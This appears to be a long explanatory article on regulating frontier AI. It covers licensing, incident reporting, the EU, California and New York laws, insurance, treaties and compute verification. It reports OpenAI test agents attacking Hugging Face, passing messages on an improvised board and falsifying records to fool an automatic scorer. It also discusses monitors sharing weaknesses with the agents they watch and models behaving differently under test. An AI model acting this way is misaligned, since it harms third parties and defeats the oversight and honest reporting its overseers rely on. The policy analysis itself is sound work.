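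The early check matters because most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test ran on a model the company never meant to release. A licence needed only for release would not have covered that model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

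Aviation shows how engineers can prove that something is very safe. American regulators expect the probability of a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be around one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers check this by measuring how often each part fails and combining the results, rather than by flying a billion hours. If an aircraft has three separate hydraulic systems, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

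The multiplication works only if the systems fail independently. An AI agent and the AI monitor watching it may have been trained on much of the same text and share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on the other. If the failures aren't independent, an evaluator has to test the whole system directly. If it passes all of *n* tests, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it detected a test as it does in real use.

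Medicine is a closer comparison in one respect, because regulators sometimes approve drugs that nobody fully understands if trials show they are safe and effective. But a drug can't detect that it is in a trial, as an AI might. A bad drug also mainly harms the people who take it, whereas an escaped AI agent could harm people who have never used AI.

Licensing also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio has suggested a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. But in his October letter to AI researchers he wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", a standard that no reactor or airliner could meet if it were taken literally.

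A regulator could start more practically by asking a company to show that its model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's evaluators relied mainly on that argument for Anthropic's July models. Under this approach, companies could continue development until their models became too capable for the argument to hold.

### Reporting accidents

Under a 1944 treaty, countries investigate serious aircraft accidents and share what they learn, so that an airline in Brazil can fix a fault that caused a crash in Japan. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots can report their own mistakes, usually without penalty. Investigators can therefore learn from near misses as well as crashes.

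AI could benefit from a similar system. Around the end of May, six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff noticed an agent using an improvised message board. If OpenAI had been required to report this, an outside expert might have recognised the danger, and other companies could have checked their own networks.

But people notice when an aircraft crashes, whereas the evidence of an AI incident may be records that only the company has and that agents may have altered. People also disagree about which incidents are worth reporting, as OpenAI's silence about the German wiki showed. Bengio therefore asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

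On 13 October he and Hinton joined more than 400 members of the scientific community in asking for an international body to standardise containment and record when it fails. They want companies to report every security incident in which containment fails, and the reports to be made public eventually, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had recently floated a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and include incident reporting, but it is still only an idea.

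OpenAI's own reporting framework, introduced in September, is the most visible progress so far. The company used it to disclose ten incidents in about a month, more than the public would otherwise have known about. But OpenAI decides how to classify each case, and it took months to disclose the two it rated "critical". Under a compulsory system, someone outside the company would set deadlines and could punish it for missing them.

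### Which rules are already binding?

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both contain binding rules for frontier developers. The AI Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to fine them from 2 August 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

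| Law, as adopted | Main threshold | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
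| New York RAISE Act | similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws creates the licence Bengio wants. Under the AI Act, developers of the largest models must test them, protect them from theft and reduce serious risks, but they don't need experts' approval before training. In California, large developers must publish their safety rules and say how much outside evaluators took part in testing, but they don't have to use outside evaluators.

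The laws might not have forced OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack either. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind most of the attack. SB 53 covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, which didn't happen here. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It's debatable whether that provision applies, since the agents falsified records mainly to fool an automatic scorer.

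A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the European law, but only $1 million for a violation in California. A fine changes a company's incentive to race only if it is larger than what the company gains by going fast, and $1 million is tiny for a frontier developer.

The American rules may also be short-lived. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 he dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes", according to RTL Today. But his administration has intervened when a particular model worried officials. For example, it asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. That was a little like licensing, but it was a request to one company, with no published standard for OpenAI to meet.

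### What would insurance add?

An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to find out how likely it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair annual premium is $50 million. If better monitoring cuts the chance to one in 10,000, the premium falls to $5 million, so the company saves money by installing any monitoring that costs less than $45 million a year, even if nobody orders it to.

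This works only if somebody can pay for the damage. If the policy covers only the first billion, better monitoring reduces the premium from 1 million to 100,000, and the company saves just 900,000 a year. Insurers also set prices from past claims, but no company has yet caused an AI catastrophe, and the worst outcomes Bengio fears might leave nobody to make a claim.

Nuclear power had the same problem. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents, so in 1957 the US Congress limited how much the industry would have to pay. Operators must still carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but the public bears much of the risk beyond that. A similar law could end up protecting AI companies. Insurance is therefore more promising for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, where a victim can add up the losses, than for extinction.

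None of the three laws requires liability insurance. The European Commission also withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so people in Europe harmed by AI still rely largely on general liability law.

### Promises between countries

Bengio told AFP that AI is an international challenge "a bit like nuclear weapons" and that the world must govern it through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international body that inspects for chemical weapons, write in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

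After the Council meeting, governments did more than its divisions had suggested they would, but little of it is binding. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which dominate frontier AI, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

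The US and China have started talking about AI. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

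An unwritten promise is easy to abandon, because each side can remember it differently. Still, the incident channel could help even without a treaty. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If they met his deadline, the framework would be ready about four months before OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

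History gives mixed evidence about whether that is realistic. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, a commentary on an earlier Council debate, objects that AI changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, more than eight years after a UN resolution proposed it in 1961. But after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, countries took only two years to agree to limit the chemicals responsible. Chemical companies' ability to develop substitutes helped. If LawZero or someone else produced a safe and competitive kind of AI, governments would find it much easier to restrict the dangerous kind.

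OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to create a standards body, RTL Today reports. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that she would invite the largest laboratories to discuss how to support the industry's efforts to pace its progress. The companies can probably write technical standards faster than diplomats can. But they would be setting the rules for themselves, and Bengio told the Council that the first thing the world needs is scientific independence from them.

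### The proposal to ban superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes further than Bengio's licensing plan. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill hasn't become law, and if it doesn't pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Casar has called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the new Congress.

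*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), a report in the magazine Reason, mainly objects that the ban would make existing AI illegal. Nobody can measure superintelligence directly, so a ban has to specify earlier warning signs, and current models may already have some of them. Casar's narrower ban has a similar difficulty. AI already writes code and runs experiments for the people who build the next model, so a law would have to specify how much of this counts as self-improvement.

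Bengio's approach avoids part of the problem by making danger the test instead of intelligence. He told the Council that nobody should develop a system "that could cause large-scale harm". A very capable system could get a licence if its developer proved it was safe. But while nobody can supply that proof, strict licensing and a ban would stop many of the same models.

### Could anyone check that countries were keeping a promise?

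A country might sign a treaty and then secretly train a forbidden model. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a deliberate pace for all frontier AI development.

Inspectors would probably start with computing power. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centre's electricity use is hard to hide. Pretraining takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold.

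But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. If each year researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability, an equally capable model would need only 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations after three years and would fall below the threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would subject more and more companies to the rules. The formula also omits reinforcement learning, which can make a model considerably more dangerous after pretraining.

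A treaty doesn't need perfect inspection, as long as inspectors usually catch a violation before it gives the violator a decisive lead. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project. Their chance of finding it is 74 per cent within six months (1 − 0.8⁶), but only 49 per cent within three. If AI makes research faster, inspectors will have less time and verification will get harder, which is a reason to negotiate early.

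### Would licences protect the big companies?

Andrew Ng's complaint that large companies want to "pull up the ladder" applies especially to licensing. The usual answer is to license only the largest models, roughly as the European and Californian thresholds do, and a start-up that can afford to train one can probably afford an audit. But this works only while the dangerous models are the large ones. If a small company learned to build an equally dangerous model cheaply, the regulator would have to choose between exempting a dangerous model and burdening small companies.

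A regulator could also become too close to the companies it oversees. American aviation officials let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, partly because those employees had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Frontier AI companies have an even larger advantage in expertise, and METR's reviewers have already had to rely on evidence that the companies chose to share. To get the independent experts Bengio demands, governments would have to pay them well enough to keep them from joining the companies, and give them the legal right to see what they needed.

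### What would people lose by waiting?

Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits of AI. Delay also harms people, because a drug that arrives a year late can't help those who died that year.

Suppose a one-year delay in frontier AI would lead to a million deaths in this way. If only people now alive count, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000 (1 million ÷ 8 billion). Someone who shares Bengio's old estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would find a reduction of that size easy to believe. Ng, who put the chance of extinction at one in 10 million, would consider the delay a terrible mistake.

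The actual loss could be much smaller, because people could keep using existing models while new ones awaited approval, and a regulator could approve a specialised medical system sooner than a general-purpose agent. The benefit could also be smaller, because a delay that affected only the most careful developers might hardly reduce the danger. The case for licensing therefore depends a good deal on whether other countries adopt it too.

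### Should careful people leave the companies?

The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026) reports that in mid-September Bengio thought governments might be approaching a turning point on regulation. By 8 October he no longer expected them to act in time, and he appealed to the companies' researchers instead. In his open letter, he asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink", and wrote that those who truly prioritise safety should leave.

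Bengio argues that safety work inside the AI companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't call the work useless. A researcher who fixes a model's worst faults makes it safer, but may also help the company release it sooner and move on to a more capable one.

Jacob Coxon had given a similar reason for leaving Anthropic a month earlier. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that safety work at the companies was real but inadequate to the pressure it was under. Bengio addressed his letter both to safety researchers and to people like Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The case for leaving is much stronger for people like Coxon, because the company loses someone who was making its models more capable rather than someone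 who was checking them.

The obvious objection is that the companies would keep building AI without their most careful employees. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided a test run didn't need to be stopped, even though responders had found its agents using the message board. A more cautious person in that job might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

People argued about this long before his letter. In the forum discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, one contributor wrote that the companies shouldn't hire for "close-to-ceremonial" roles and should openly admit that they were scaling up recklessly. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a contributor responds to the worry about less capable replacements by saying it is limiting to see the choice only as an individual one. If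 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at these companies, the contributor argues, a whole community would realise it might need to start restricting harmful work there. That may be true, but a few scattered resignations would remove careful people without alerting the community.

Researchers who leave AI companies can still influence them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. At METR he can criticise any of them from outside.

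Outside evaluators still need help from people inside. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that safety staff see risks before anyone else and depend on close work with outside experts. They say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if a company can dismiss its careful employees, staying gives them less influence than they may hope, and if they all leave, METR will have fewer people to talk to.

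Bengio's appeal has found some public support. At a policy summit in Ottawa in November, Craig Scott called for a response to AI risk on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) says Bengio's appeal fits with efforts to slow the release of unsafe models and allow time for regulation and safer designs.

Employees could also threaten to leave without actually leaving. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within days. They were defending their chief executive, not asking for a slowdown, but they showed how much power a company's staff have when they act together. If as many researchers refused to train the next model without an outside safety review, they might achieve more than by resigning one at a time.
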